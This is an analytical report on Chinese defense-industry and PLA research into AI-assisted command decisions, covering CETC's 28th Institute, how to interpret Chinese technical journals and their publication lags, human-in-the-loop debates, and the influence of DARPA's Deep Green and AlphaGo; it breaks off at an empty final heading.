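# Chinese defense-industry research on AI-assisted military command decisions

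## How the PLA makes command decisions and who builds its command systems

Chinese defense-industry research on AI-assisted command aims to develop software for the headquarters of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The programs under study process incoming reports, estimate what the enemy is doing, draft plans, test them in simulated battles and recommend one to the commander. Much of the published work comes from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state conglomerate for defense electronics, and above all from its 28th Research Institute in Nanjing (the 28th Institute). Researchers at the PLA's own universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences write on the same problems.

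### From reports to orders

The PLA's command decision process has six steps. The headquarters gathers information and judges the situation, the commander forms a resolve, the staff draft a plan, and the headquarters issues orders and then controls their execution. The resolve (决心) is the commander's formal decision on the aim and method of an operation, and the detailed planning supports it.

The US Army's 2021 manual on Chinese tactics, *ATP 7-100.3*, divides the process a little differently. It lists five planning steps for the PLA's ground force (assess the situation, make decisions, issue orders, organize coordination, organize support) and describes the overall process as broadly similar to the American method. This is an outsider's reading of PLA practice, but it specifies what each step has to produce. The following operation, invented for illustration, shows how the steps fit together.

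A higher commander orders a PLA brigade to capture a bridge intact by dawn. In PLA ground offensives, the higher commander designates the objective and names the force that must take it, according to *Planning the Offense*, an American summary of PLA practice. Reports from drones, patrols and radio intercepts then place three enemy companies near the river, two at the bridge and one at a ford upstream.

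The staff now have to turn these reports into a judgement. The manual lists four things to assess: terrain, enemy forces, friendly forces, and other considerations such as civilians and politics. Here the staff conclude that the enemy means to hold the bridge until reinforcements arrive at noon. They are inferring the enemy's intent, which no sensor reported, and they could be wrong.

The brigade has twelve companies, so it outnumbers the defenders four to one. According to the manual, PLA guidelines recommend this ratio of maneuver forces for an attack. The commander can spread this advantage or concentrate it. Sending eight companies to the ford gives a ratio of eight to one there and leaves only two to one at the bridge. The commander's resolve, or choice of aim and method, is to accept the weaker ratio at the bridge, because the troops there need only pin the defenders down while the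 main force crosses upstream and attacks them from behind.

The staff still have much to plan, including routes, timings, artillery targets, radio frequencies, fuel and evacuation of the wounded. Most of this work is laborious. In the manual's sequence, they first write the commander's concept into an order, then refine it as they synchronize the units and arrange outside support. Ideally, commanders give orders to their subordinates as a group, so that everyone can ask questions. Control begins once the troops move. At half past four a drone finds mines at the ford, and the brigade must decide within minutes whether to clear them, look for another crossing or strengthen the attack on the bridge.

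A PLA commander makes decisions with other senior officers, so software that advises "the commander" would be advising a small committee. Vermilion China's *The PLA Battalion Template*, a newsletter article on PLA ground units, describes a brigade planning meeting between the commander, the political commissar (the Communist Party's officer in the unit) and the chief of staff. *Planning and Organizing Army Operations and Command Post Operations*, written for American officers, identifies the political officers' role in command as a key difference from US practice.

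Western militaries usually describe the same cycle as the observe-orient-decide-act loop, or OODA loop, which comes from the US Air Force officer John Boyd. Gathering information corresponds to observing, judging the situation to orienting, forming the resolve and the plan to deciding, and orders and control to acting. The report of mines at the ford starts the loop again. Chinese writers describe similar cycles. A Chinese author named Tang, quoted in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, describes a cycle of "detection, judgement, decision, action" in which the faster side deprives its enemy of time to react. Speed is also much of AI's appeal. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study of Chinese journal articles for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that Chinese strategists expect AI to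 shorten the loop.

The loop is less detailed than the six steps, though. It puts choosing the ford and allocating radio frequencies under one verb, and a commander might willingly let a machine allocate the frequencies but still choose the ford personally.

PLA leaders have seen weaknesses in how commanders handle nearly all of these steps. From 2015 the leaders, including Xi Jinping, complained of "five incapables": some commanders could not judge the situation, understand the intentions of higher authorities, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The PLA first responded with harder training against realistic opponents, and *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025), a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, warns against dismissing the progress since then. The PLA's second response is to buy software. In March 2026 The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement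 documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarized work by three CSET researchers, including Bresnick, who read PLA purchase requests from the past three years. They argue that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command, and that AI decision systems are supposed to anticipate an adversary's moves and make up for the PLA's thin combat experience.

The shortage of experience extends to the top. In January 2026 China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department, whose posts are now vacant. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, calls them the last two men at that level with substantial operational experience, and infers that the same distrust of commanders is behind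 both the purges and the turn to AI.

### Command information systems and intelligentization

The brigade at the bridge depends on a command information system, which is the networks, databases and software that a headquarters uses to follow the battle, plan and give orders. Kania treats the term as comparable to the Western C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). The system carries the drone's report to the headquarters, puts the enemy companies on a shared map, stores the state of each friendly unit and sends the order out. It also has to survive in battle. According to *ATP 7-100.3*, a PLA ground force may run up to four command posts, including a reserve post that backs up the others. The reserve post is smaller and less capable than the main post but must be able to carry out all of the main post's operations.

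None of this requires AI. A conventional system can deliver every report correctly and leave the staff to work out that the enemy is waiting for noon. PLA writers describe the difference between such a system and an AI-based one as part of a larger modernization in three overlapping phases. Mechanization (机械化) gives the brigade its armored vehicles and guns. Informatization (信息化) links them with sensors and headquarters, so that a position seen by one unit appears on everyone's screen. Intelligentization (智能化) adds AI and related technologies. In a headquarters, software then does part of the assessing, planning or directing, which PLA writers call intelligent command. In the example, a program might infer the enemy's intent, propose the ford, or simulate both attacks before anyone moves, much as the American research program Deep Green was meant to do.

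The PLA has published no official doctrine that defines intelligentized warfare, according to Bresnick (2024), who adds that the definitions of both intelligentization and informatization remain deliberately vague. Requests from China's leadership are not much clearer. Shortly before the PLA's 99th anniversary in August 2026, Xi asked for deeper use of AI in operational planning and command systems, according to Alo's *Počinje rat budućnosti*, a Serbian news report. Either a better map display or a program that writes the whole plan could satisfy that request. The technical papers therefore matter more than engineering papers normally would, because their designs have to be specific where official language is vague. However, these designs are their authors' proposals, and Bresnick does not claim that the authors he read have influence within the PLA.

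### CETC and the 28th Institute

CETC has supplied the PLA's command systems for decades, as Kania notes, and its 28th Institute designs them. Jamestown Foundation's *A Model Company*, written when CETC was ten years old, found that most of the group's products and services went to state and military customers and that its institutes worked more or less autonomously. The 28th Institute also does civilian work in air and road traffic control. In 2018 it set up a joint laboratory with the internet company Baidu to bring big data, AI and cloud computing into command information systems. CETC's chief scientist, Lan Yushi, has called such systems the smart "brain" of a force. At the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow, the institute presented a command and control system for joint combat in several domains, which reportedly combined reconnaissance and intelligence data and gave commanders "intelligent" assistance.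 Exhibition claims are sales material and weak evidence of what PLA units have in service. Kania thinks the real work almost certainly goes further than the public displays.

Some of the institute's research on command is done in its Information Systems Engineering Laboratory. Researchers there specialize in systems engineering, optimization theory, data mining, machine learning and "intelligent decision making", according to the author list of Mao, Diao and colleagues (2024), *A framework of force of information influence and application for C4KISR system*. The K in "C4KISR" stands for "kill". According to its abstract, the paper treats a force as a chain of nodes that sense, process intelligence, decide and fire, and uses information entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty, to calculate how strongly information from one node influences the next. The team tested the method in a simulated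 air defense battle. One of the nine authors also belongs to a numbered PLA unit in Nanjing, so the institute's customer took part in the research. The institute also publishes a journal, *Command Information Systems and Technology*. The public database OpenSanctions, in its entry *China Electronics Technology Group Corporation No. 28 Institute*, lists CETC 28 and NRIEE among the institute's other English names and marks it as export-controlled.

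Several other kinds of organization publish on the same subject. The National University of Defense Technology, the National Defense University and the Army Engineering University belong to the PLA, train its officers and also build software. The National University of Defense Technology developed the wargame-playing program War Skull, and as far as Kania's account shows, CETC had no part in it. The Academy of Military Science, also a PLA body, works more closely on doctrine, and the reforms of the past decade directed it to combine new technologies with new operational concepts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a civilian state academy with institutes across the natural sciences and computing. A paper from a PLA university may reflect how officers think about command, while one from the 28th Institute is better evidence of what a supplier believes it can build and sell. A paper from the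 Chinese Academy of Sciences may be motivated more by an interesting machine-learning problem than by any military requirement.

Bresnick looked closely at 59 Chinese articles on obstacles to military AI and found a fairly even mix of affiliations: PLA affiliates wrote 20, defense-industry researchers 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. The other 11 listed no affiliation or one outside these groups. A laboratory's name alone does not always identify the employer. Kania credits a 2024 paper on language-model agents for command to a "PLA National Key Laboratory of Information Systems Engineering", while Mao and colleagues give the almost identically named laboratory an address inside the 28th Institute. These could be two laboratories or one that answers to two organizations.

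### Where the human stands

Debates about military AI commonly distinguish three positions for a person. Suppose that during the fight at the bridge, a program finds an enemy mortar and matches a gun to it. With a human *in* the loop, the gun fires only if an officer approves the shot. With a human *on* the loop, the gun fires unless an officer who is watching stops it. With a human *out of* the loop, the gun fires without human involvement, although people wrote the system's rules and chose to switch it on.

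The PLA's official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, uses the same three terms. Lim describes its position as bounded delegation, in which commanders may grant machines some autonomy but keep the authority to intervene, because only a human can bear the responsibility for war. Articles that explicitly assert the commander's final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the paper's articles on AI in general rose somewhat more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. Lim counted keywords in an organ of the Central Military Commission, so the figures reflect what the institution has been willing to print rather than what officers believe. Kania's impression is that the wider PLA discussion is more pragmatic than the debate in NATO countries and focused more on operational advantage than on human control as an absolute requirement, though PLA leaders do recognize the importance of the human element.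 In 2016 Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, predicted that a composite of human and machine would become the highest form of intelligence.

The three positions are of limited use for describing planning software because they only describe who authorizes an action. A decision aid, meaning software that informs or recommends but gives no orders, leaves a human in the loop by definition, however much of the analysis it does. Suppose the brigade's software had offered and ranked three versions of a frontal attack on the bridge. The commander would still have had the authority to decide and could have picked any of the three, but nobody would have mentioned the ford, and the program would already have settled most of the decision.

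A promise that "the commander decides" does not specify which steps in the command process, from the first report to the control of the battle, Chinese researchers want machines to take over and which they reserve for people, so each step has to be examined separately.

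## What command-and-control journals can show about intentions

Most of the open evidence on those steps comes from Chinese technical journals such as the 28th Institute's *Command Information System and Technology* (指挥信息系统与技术). A public Chinese index lists each article's authors, their employers, keywords and an abstract in Chinese and English, with a code to scan for the full article. The abstract is a single paragraph that usually describes what a system should do, with little on how well the system does it.

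Some articles propose whole command architectures, while others describe a single tool. *Command and Control of Manned/Unmanned Cluster* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024), written entirely by researchers at the 28th Institute, surveys foreign work on crewed and uncrewed vehicles that fight together. According to its abstract, it then proposes its own command architecture and lists four technologies to develop, including secure communications and shared task planning. *Fire Planning Technology Based on Intelligent Scheduling Strategy* (Zhang, Kong and Huang, 2024) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones, to help staff prepare fire plans. The journal also publishes work with outside partners. *Design of Battle Management System Based on Workflow Engine* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), whose byline includes the Beijing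 Institute of Tracking and Communication Technology, describes software for attacking moving targets.

CETC has at least one other house journal, the *Journal of China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology*, which its research academy runs. An old Oriprobe catalogue entry lists the academy's own research and staff training among the journal's purposes.

The 716 Institute of China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation (the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute) sponsors *Command Control & Simulation*, which dates from 1979, according to Oriprobe. A sponsor may write little of its own journal. The bylines in Oriprobe's table of contents for the second issue of 2016 show that PLA schools, offices and numbered units contributed to 24 of the 28 articles, while the 716 Institute wrote two.

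Oriprobe lists a research society for the field and an associated information network as the organizers of *Fire Control & Command Control*. The public index lists no sponsor for the *Journal of Command and Control*, whose contributors include civilian academics. *Firepower Allocation Method for a Missile Group under Variable Communication* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a space-industry institute, and *OODA Ring Theory for Complex Decision-making* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes from the Harbin Institute of Technology.

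*Systems Engineering and Electronics* has a Chinese edition and an English one, the *Journal of Systems Engineering and Electronics*. Eshukan, a Chinese journal directory, lists the English edition's sponsors, including the national societies for astronautics and systems engineering, as well as the defense technology academy of the missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation. The Chinese edition probably has much the same backing, since one set of misconduct rules covers both editions.

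### What stands between a paper and a policy

Every article in these journals has passed at least one secrecy review that readers cannot see. The submission rules of *Systems Engineering and Electronics* require authors to get a certificate from their employer's secrecy office. On the journal's secrecy-review form (2026), the employer confirms that the paper and the project that funded it involve no state secrets, work secrets or "internal sensitive information". Authors accept responsibility for the same claim in the journal's author undertaking (2026). According to the journal's description of its review process, the editors accept no paper without the stamped form. The practice extends to civilian science. The *Journal of Electronics & Information Technology*, which an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences runs jointly with a department of the national science foundation, also requires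 a secrecy certificate in its 2026 submission guidelines.

The third category on the form is broad enough to let an employer withhold material that is not secret. An employer will probably clear a general method for ranking plans, but probably not a rule about when software may open fire without approval. The absence of such rules from the journals is therefore weak evidence that they do not exist.

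Authors also censor themselves. Bresnick notes that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so he treats recommendations for improvement as signs of what authors think is missing. The state may also remove whole publications. Self-censorship is a particular problem for claims about human control, because the *PLA Daily* already insists on the commander's authority, and an engineer who writes that the commander decides is repeating the official position at no risk. A design that gives the commander ten seconds to object would be much better evidence of how much control the commander is meant to have.

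Some articles may exist mainly because their authors needed a publication, though the evidence is indirect. Under its misconduct rules, *Systems Engineering and Electronics* forbids authors to submit the same article to two journals or to rework an old one without a new method or result, and its editors check manuscripts for copying at several stages. The editors probably wouldn't take these precautions if nobody tried such things, but the rules don't show how often it happens.

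Readers can easily mistake reviews of foreign programs for Chinese plans. *Analysis and Inspiration of US Military Combat Information Center* (He and Sun, 2016), from the 716 Institute, discusses the room from which officers direct a US warship in battle and what others can learn from it. *Research on Development of Air and Missile Defense of Tactical Command and Control System* (Gao, Wang and Wang), from the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, analyzes American and Russian systems and ends with suggestions.

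A single article can both report on a foreign system and propose a Chinese one. Yang and colleagues write that C2BMC, the American command network for missile defense, inspired their own design. A reader who finds a sentence about automated decisions in such an article has to check whose system it describes. Even a Chinese design may reflect the engineers' admiration for an American program more than any request from the PLA.

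Finally, the authors may not know what the PLA is doing. Bresnick points out that those outside the PLA probably have limited access to sensitive work, and that even PLA authors may not know about the latest systems or may not be allowed to discuss them.

### The case for reading them anyway

Engineers at the 28th Institute write in Chinese for other people who build command systems. Bresnick thinks it unlikely that authors with such readers would misrepresent a technology on purpose. A false result meant for foreign analysts would also mislead the author's colleagues, and possibly the customer. Secrecy review removes material, but what is left can still describe a method accurately.

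The papers are probably most reliable on what their authors consider difficult. Yang and colleagues write that the traditional "one order and one move" style of command cannot keep up with moving and fleeting targets. They propose software that forwards information, makes decisions with models and starts the next function automatically. There is no obvious reason to doubt their sincerity, and the passage is good evidence that engineers at a major supplier find step-by-step approval too slow for such targets.

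However, honest engineers can still be wrong about what the PLA will allow. It is unclear from the abstract whether an officer would approve the whole sequence beforehand or could stop it halfway. The PLA would decide that in its regulations, and it might set stricter rules than the engineers expected.

Agreement among several institutions strengthens an inference, provided they reached their views separately. If a PLA university, a CETC institute and a civilian laboratory all leave the choice of objective to the commander, this suggests a shared expectation, but their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than three if they all took the arrangement from the same American program.

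### How to read an article page

A journal's name is a poor guide to who did the work. *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Command and Control* (Zhang Dongge, Yu Minggang et al., 2024) appeared in *Command Control & Simulation*, the journal of the shipbuilding industry's 716 Institute, but it is PLA work. Its byline lists no shipbuilder, only the PLA's Army Engineering University in Nanjing and PLA Unit 32112 in Hegang, in China's far northeast.

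A five-digit number like this is a PLA unit's public designation and conceals its real name and task. It shows that someone who works at the unit contributed to the article, but not that the unit commissioned the research or uses the result. Someone from another numbered unit also contributed to the C4KISR paper by Mao and colleagues.

The funding line in Zhang Dongge and colleagues' paper lists the National Natural Science Foundation of China, so a civilian funder supported a PLA university's work on command. But a listed grant may not have funded all of the work. Mao and colleagues credit a provincial science foundation with a grant whose number begins with 2023, although the journal received their manuscript in February 2022. If those digits are a year, the grant came after the first version of the paper. A missing funding line proves little, because the secrecy form also covers the funding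 project, and authors cannot name a secret project.

E-mail addresses sometimes help identify the institution behind a paper. A review of target-selection methods by Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2025) gives an address at cetc.com.cn, which points to the CETC group but not to a particular institute. *A Review of Intelligent Decision-making in Military System-of-Systems Engineering* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) gives an address at the National University of Defense Technology.

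The dates are the most useful part of the page for anyone who wants to trace how PLA thinking changes. Both editions of *Systems Engineering and Electronics* print the day on which the editors received a manuscript. The table compares that day with the publication date for Mao and colleagues and for three later papers:

- Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Research on digital twin for command and control system*, on virtual copies of command systems
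- Jiao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme*, on software that recommends plans
- Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, on language models for command data

| Paper | Received | Published | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 12 January 2024 | 28 March 2025 | 14.5 |
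| Qiu and colleagues | 20 November 2024 | 25 March 2026 | 16 |
| Mao and colleagues | 14 February 2022 | 18 April 2024 | 26 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 25 October 2023 | 25 March 2026 | 29 |

The average lag is 21 months, but other papers moved faster. Zheng and colleagues waited ten and a half months, and Ge, Xia and colleagues (2020) waited eight for a paper on simulating command processes, though Wang and colleagues waited 27. At *Electronics Optics & Control*, *Combination Weighting and FCE Based Evaluation for Human-Computer Interaction Effectiveness* (Tian, Song and colleagues, 2024) and *Application and Development Trend of Information Fusion for Battlefield Situation Awareness* (Huang, Fang and Weng, 2024) each took 13 months. *Research Status and Development of Intelligent Optimization Methods for Mission Schemes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) was the quickest, taking about seven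 months at the *Journal of Unmanned Undersea Systems*. The median of all ten is about 14 months. Ten papers from four journals are not a representative sample, but they show that a paper's publication year can be badly misleading.

*Systems Engineering and Electronics* gives authors 20 days for each round of revision, according to its description of the process, so revision accounts for little of the delay. Outside review, secrecy clearance and the queue for space presumably take up most of the rest. Authors can still update a manuscript while they wait. Jiao and colleagues cite an article from a journal's tenth issue of 2024, so they were still changing their reference list about a year after submission. A sensible date for the ideas in their paper is late 2023 to late 2024, rather than 2026.

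Publication lag matters most where technology or policy changes quickly. Qiu and colleagues last consulted their online sources in October 2024 and cite models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2-VL, so their paper is poor evidence of which language models Chinese command engineers were using when it appeared in March 2026. In summer 2026, Xi asked for deeper use of AI in operational planning. With lags of seven to 29 months, a manuscript submitted in response that August would appear between March 2027 and January 2029, so papers on planning software that are already in print cannot be responses to his request.

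### Ranking the evidence

Journal articles are also fairly weak evidence about human control in the PLA. The main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are concept papers, experiments, patents, tenders, exercises and fielded systems. Nearly everything in the command-and-control journals is a concept paper or an experiment.

Concept papers show which ideas their authors consider respectable. *Some Thought on Innovative Development of Intelligent Command and Control* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls for a command system that merges humans and machines. Most of its authors are at the PLA's National Defense University, so the paper establishes interest in the idea at an important PLA school. It does not establish whether the commander or the software would prevail when they disagree.

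Experiments can establish that a program performs a task under stated conditions. *Efficiency Evaluation of Operational Decision-Making Agent Based on Fusing Weight Method* (2024), by Zhang Renwen, Lai Jun and colleagues at the Army Engineering University, compares six AI agents (programs that choose their own moves) in a simulated attack by a combined-arms ground unit. The researchers considered win rate alone too crude a measure, so they combined several. The six criteria named in the abstract include effective decisions, fulfillment of the operational intent and efficient training, but none concerns how easily an officer could supervise the agent. This does not mean that the researchers want unsupervised agents in war. The experiment was not about human control, and a person could hardly approve every move of a program that trains by playing thousands of games.

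Patents rank above experiments here because they are closer to a product. The applicant has to define the mechanism and considers it worth protecting. Patents are weaker evidence that a design works, since an inventor can patent something that nobody ever builds. If a patent's claims include a step in which the commander confirms the plan, human confirmation is part of the protected design, but the claims would not establish that the PLA wants the design or would keep that step.

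**Tenders** are the first evidence on the list to come from the customer. If a PLA unit asked for software that drafts a plan in two minutes and lets an officer halt it at any stage, those requirements would be direct evidence of what the unit wants, which no engineer's paper can provide. The tender would not show that a supplier delivered the software or that officers ever used the halt function.

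An observer at an exercise could record whether a commander ever rejected a recommendation from the software and what happened next. Official reports of exercises are selective, though, and a commander who trusts the software when no lives are at stake may not trust it in a real attack.

Fielded systems are the strongest evidence because they show what software PLA units have and what it permits, but even they do not fully establish intentions. The same program might run with a human in the loop or on the loop, and a unit could switch between the two in a moment. Even with a human in the loop, an officer might approve forty fire missions in ten minutes, one click each. The log would show forty approvals, but not whether the officer exercised any judgment. To determine that, an analyst would also need the unit's regulations, its training records and a count of the recommendations its officers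 rejected.

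## How Deep Green and AlphaGo shaped the research agenda

Chinese papers on intelligent command from 2016 repeatedly refer to two foreign projects: Deep Green, an American attempt to build planning software for army commanders, and AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go. Chinese researchers got an idea of what command software might do from Deep Green and a possible way to make it work from AlphaGo.

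### How Deep Green worked

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, invited proposals for Deep Green in 2007. Colonel John Surdu, who ran the program, had served in a brigade headquarters where events often overturned a plan before anyone could carry it out. AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, an article based on an interview with him before work began, explains that staffs traditionally prepare only one or two courses of action, or candidate plans stating which forces do what, where and when. If the enemy does something those plans don't cover, the commander has nothing prepared. Surdu defined surprise as the point in a battle when a commander has no options, and he wanted software to make it rarer.

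Under this design, the commander of the brigade that has to capture a bridge intact by dawn draws an arrow on a screen to show the move to the ford. The commander says that eight companies will cross there while four pin down the defenders at the bridge. A program called the Commander's Associate interprets the drawing and the speech, infers what the commander intends and fills in the details of a brigade plan. The commander and staff can sketch several options, and the system also accepts options for the enemy.

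A simulator called Blitzkrieg then projects what could follow from each combination of options. To get a range of outcomes from ordinary combat models, analysts had to run them hundreds or thousands of times and sort the results. DARPA wanted qualitatively different futures. For example, when two forces meet, one might collapse quickly, one might break off, leaving the winner to decide whether to pursue, or both might withdraw with heavy losses. Blitzkrieg estimates the likelihood of each outcome and continues the simulation from each one, so the futures form a branching graph.

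A monitoring program called Crystal Ball compares this graph with reports from the real operation. Suppose the ford plan could lead to the three futures in the table below, and a drone then sees trucks driving from the bridge towards the ford. Bayes' rule revises the probability of each future by multiplying its old probability by the chance of that sighting in that future, then rescaling the results so they add up to 100%. The numbers are invented, and Deep Green's engineers may have used a different method.

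| Future | Probability before | Chance of the sighting | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy stays at the bridge | 60% | 10% | 22% |
| Enemy moves troops to the ford | 25% | 80% | 73% |
| Enemy blows up the bridge | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Planning continues throughout the fight. Crystal Ball now prompts the commander to sketch a response to the enemy's move while the trucks are still on the road. When a decision is due, the Commander's Associate shows the options and their likely consequences.

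Crystal Ball also deletes futures that have become very improbable, which is a weakness in the design because an unlikely future can still be disastrous. The bridge now has only a 5% chance of being demolished, but its demolition would ruin a mission to capture it intact. The program scores each future for value and flexibility as well as likelihood, but DARPA's solicitation, which Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid* quotes at length, mentions only likelihood as the basis for deletion.

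Surdu contrasted Deep Green, in which people would generate the options and make the decisions, with research in which computers generate options for people to choose from. The solicitation gives a practical reason: "Leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action." DARPA nevertheless planned to fund modest work on generating options automatically, at first by having software vary the ones people had created. In the long term, it envisioned both the commander and the computer proposing plans.

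### How the program ended

DARPA spent $10.9 million on Deep Green in fiscal year 2009 and expected to spend another $37 million over the next two years, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010). By then the program had sketching and speech tools, fast simulation models and a way to evaluate possible futures automatically, but it had not yet combined the main components into a prototype. For fiscal year 2011, DARPA planned to test the system in exercises against a live, thinking enemy and finish transferring it to command systems already in the field.

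The program has since ended, and it is unclear how much of it the Army adopted. Budget documents describe what an agency hopes to do, so this one does not show that the exercises took place. Defense Industry Daily had been unsure whether Deep Green could solve all the problems it was meant to address. It noted that very few DARPA projects succeed completely, and that the agency could claim success if some elements reached working systems, even if the program as a whole did not prove viable.

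Before the work began, a pilot project had shown that software could recognize a commander's sketches, but Surdu said that getting it to understand the plan behind the symbols was a major hurdle.

### What AlphaGo added

Deep Green's first-phase goal was to generate three options each for friendly and enemy forces and analyze them in under 30 minutes. By the end of the third phase, it was supposed to do this in only three minutes. Three options on each side make nine combinations. If both sides have three new options at every stage, there are 6,561 possible futures after four stages, not counting chance events.

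Go has the same problem on a larger scale. A player often has around 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 3.9 billion sequences. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, used neural networks to make the search manageable. One network picked out promising moves. If it kept only five at each turn, looking four moves ahead would mean considering 625 sequences. Another network estimated who would win from a given position, so the program could evaluate the position without playing the game to its end.

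Guo Xiaoxiao, Li and Mei (2016), in *Deep learning applied to games*, contrast AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and attribute AlphaGo's success largely to deep learning. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in March 2016. A commentary in Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese newspaper, argued that the match had overturned the belief that computers calculate well but judge positions poorly. It also reported professional players' view that AlphaGo was weaker in open, complex positions.

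A headquarters constantly needs this kind of judgement. If a network could assess whether the attack at the ford was going well, the staff would not have to simulate every possible fight to its end. But war is much harder than Go. Go players see the whole board and know exactly what counts as winning, whereas the brigade sees only what its sensors detect. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* that even wargames differ from Go in their asymmetry, randomness and high-risk decisions.

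### What Chinese authors concluded in 2016

Chinese interest in Deep Green came before AlphaGo. *Analysis and Inspiration to Intelligent Command and Control* (Li, 2018) cites two Chinese papers from 2013, one reviewing Deep Green's key technologies and the other considering its effect on command and control. In 2016 the *Journal of Command and Control* published articles on one or both projects in three successive issues. The first, by Hu Xiaofeng and a co-author, drew lessons from Deep Green. The second, by Tao, Wu and Hu, explained how AlphaGo worked and discussed military uses of AI. The third, by Jin Xin, drew lessons for intelligent command from both projects.

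The journal of CETC's 28th Institute opened its third issue of 2016 with an article by Hu, Guo Shengming and He Xiaoyuan on what Deep Green and AlphaGo revealed about the challenges of building intelligent command systems. All three worked at the PLA's National Defense University, so the article is PLA work, but the institute's engineers could read it in their own journal.

Another of Hu's 2016 articles, quoted in the Lancaster University study *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, credits Deep Green and AlphaGo with giving Chinese researchers "a lot of inspiration". Hu considered AI unusually urgent. He thought an army could catch up in mechanization by buying new equipment and gradually catch up in informatization. But he warned that an army that fell behind in intelligentization might never catch up, because a war might not leave it enough time. He also cautioned against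 hoping for quick success.

The most technical of these arguments is in Guo, He and colleagues (2016), *Challenges and trends in intelligent military information system*. All five authors were at the National Defense University, and the journal received the manuscript on 30 June, less than four months after AlphaGo's match against Lee. According to the abstract, technologies for understanding, reasoning and decision-making had become the bottleneck in military information systems. The paper uses Deep Green to analyze the shortcomings of existing command systems and proposes deep learning as a way to address them. The team then trained networks on data from the university's wargame exercises, which made preliminary judgements of the threat a force posed and whether a situation was favorable.

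This approach is much closer to AlphaGo than to Deep Green. Deep Green took options from a person and simulated their consequences, while Guo's team tried to teach software to evaluate a situation directly. Their data came from the university's wargames, so the networks could at best learn what tends to happen in those games.

### Was machine understanding the bottleneck?

The claim is persuasive for Deep Green. If the software fails to infer that the enemy at the bridge is waiting for reinforcements due at noon, it will simulate an enemy with the wrong plan. Running the simulation ten thousand times instead of a hundred would only make the wrong answer more precise. Surdu's major hurdle was also a problem of understanding, since a faster simulator doesn't help if the software has misinterpreted the commander's sketch.

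Computing power also mattered. Guo and colleagues do not dismiss it in their abstract, which does not mention computing speed. DARPA wanted to cut Deep Green's analysis from 30 minutes to three, which was partly a demand for speed. AlphaGo's judgement depended on a great deal of computing, and its distributed version used 280 graphics processors. Machine learning uses processors and data to produce something like understanding, so a shortage of either can limit what a system understands.

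Later Chinese writing supports this objection. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), a study of 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020, found that Chinese authors described three major obstacles to military AI: limited access to data, too few people with the right security clearances and technical knowledge, and a lack of the advanced chips needed for neural networks. These obstacles affect many kinds of military AI, so the finding doesn't establish what would have held back a Chinese Deep Green, but it does make it hard to treat computing as a solved problem.

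The word "understanding" also covers both evaluating a position and inferring what the enemy wants. AlphaGo could estimate who was winning, and Guo's team tried to make similar estimates for a battle, but neither task requires a program to infer intentions. In Go the opponent always aims to win the game, but at the bridge the enemy might be waiting for noon, preparing to withdraw or hoping to draw the brigade into a trap. A network could correctly rate the brigade's position as poor without identifying the enemy's plan. AlphaGo was therefore good evidence that machines could learn to evaluate positions, but much weaker evidence that they could learn to infer an enemy's intentions.

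### From Deep Green to the requirements of 2022

Chinese researchers continued to take their examples from American programs. Li based his suggestions for intelligent command systems on three of them: Deep Green, ALPHA (which fought simulated air battles), and the Commander's Virtual Staff. By 2020 the 28th Institute's journal was publishing articles on mosaic warfare, DARPA's idea of combining many small, replaceable units in whatever way a battle requires. Mosaic warfare makes planning harder because the staff have far more combinations to consider.

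In 2022 Zheng Shaoqiu, a co-author of that article, and other colleagues published a paper in *Fire Control & Command Control* on intelligent operations and the command technologies they require. Its title marks a change of subject from what China could learn from foreign projects, the topic of the 2016 papers, to what Chinese forces would need. Both journals publish outside authors, so publication in them alone does not establish that Zheng works for CETC, and the 2022 paper cannot safely be read as a statement of what the 28th Institute wants to build.

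Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Command and Control and Its Envisioned Future Typical Modes*, cite Zheng's paper along with two of the 2016 articles and give a list of functions in their abstract. They expect intelligent command to take four forms:

- situational awareness, with humans and machines working in parallel
- command decisions that combine human and machine
- control and coordination through constant interaction between the two
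- combat evaluation that runs a virtual battle alongside the real one

The last of these closely resembles Crystal Ball, which also compared simulated futures with actual events. But the list gives the machine a larger role than Deep Green did, because the machine shares in the decision instead of only exploring options that people have drawn. The abstract does not specify whose choice prevails when the human and the machine disagree.

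### How much of this is copied?

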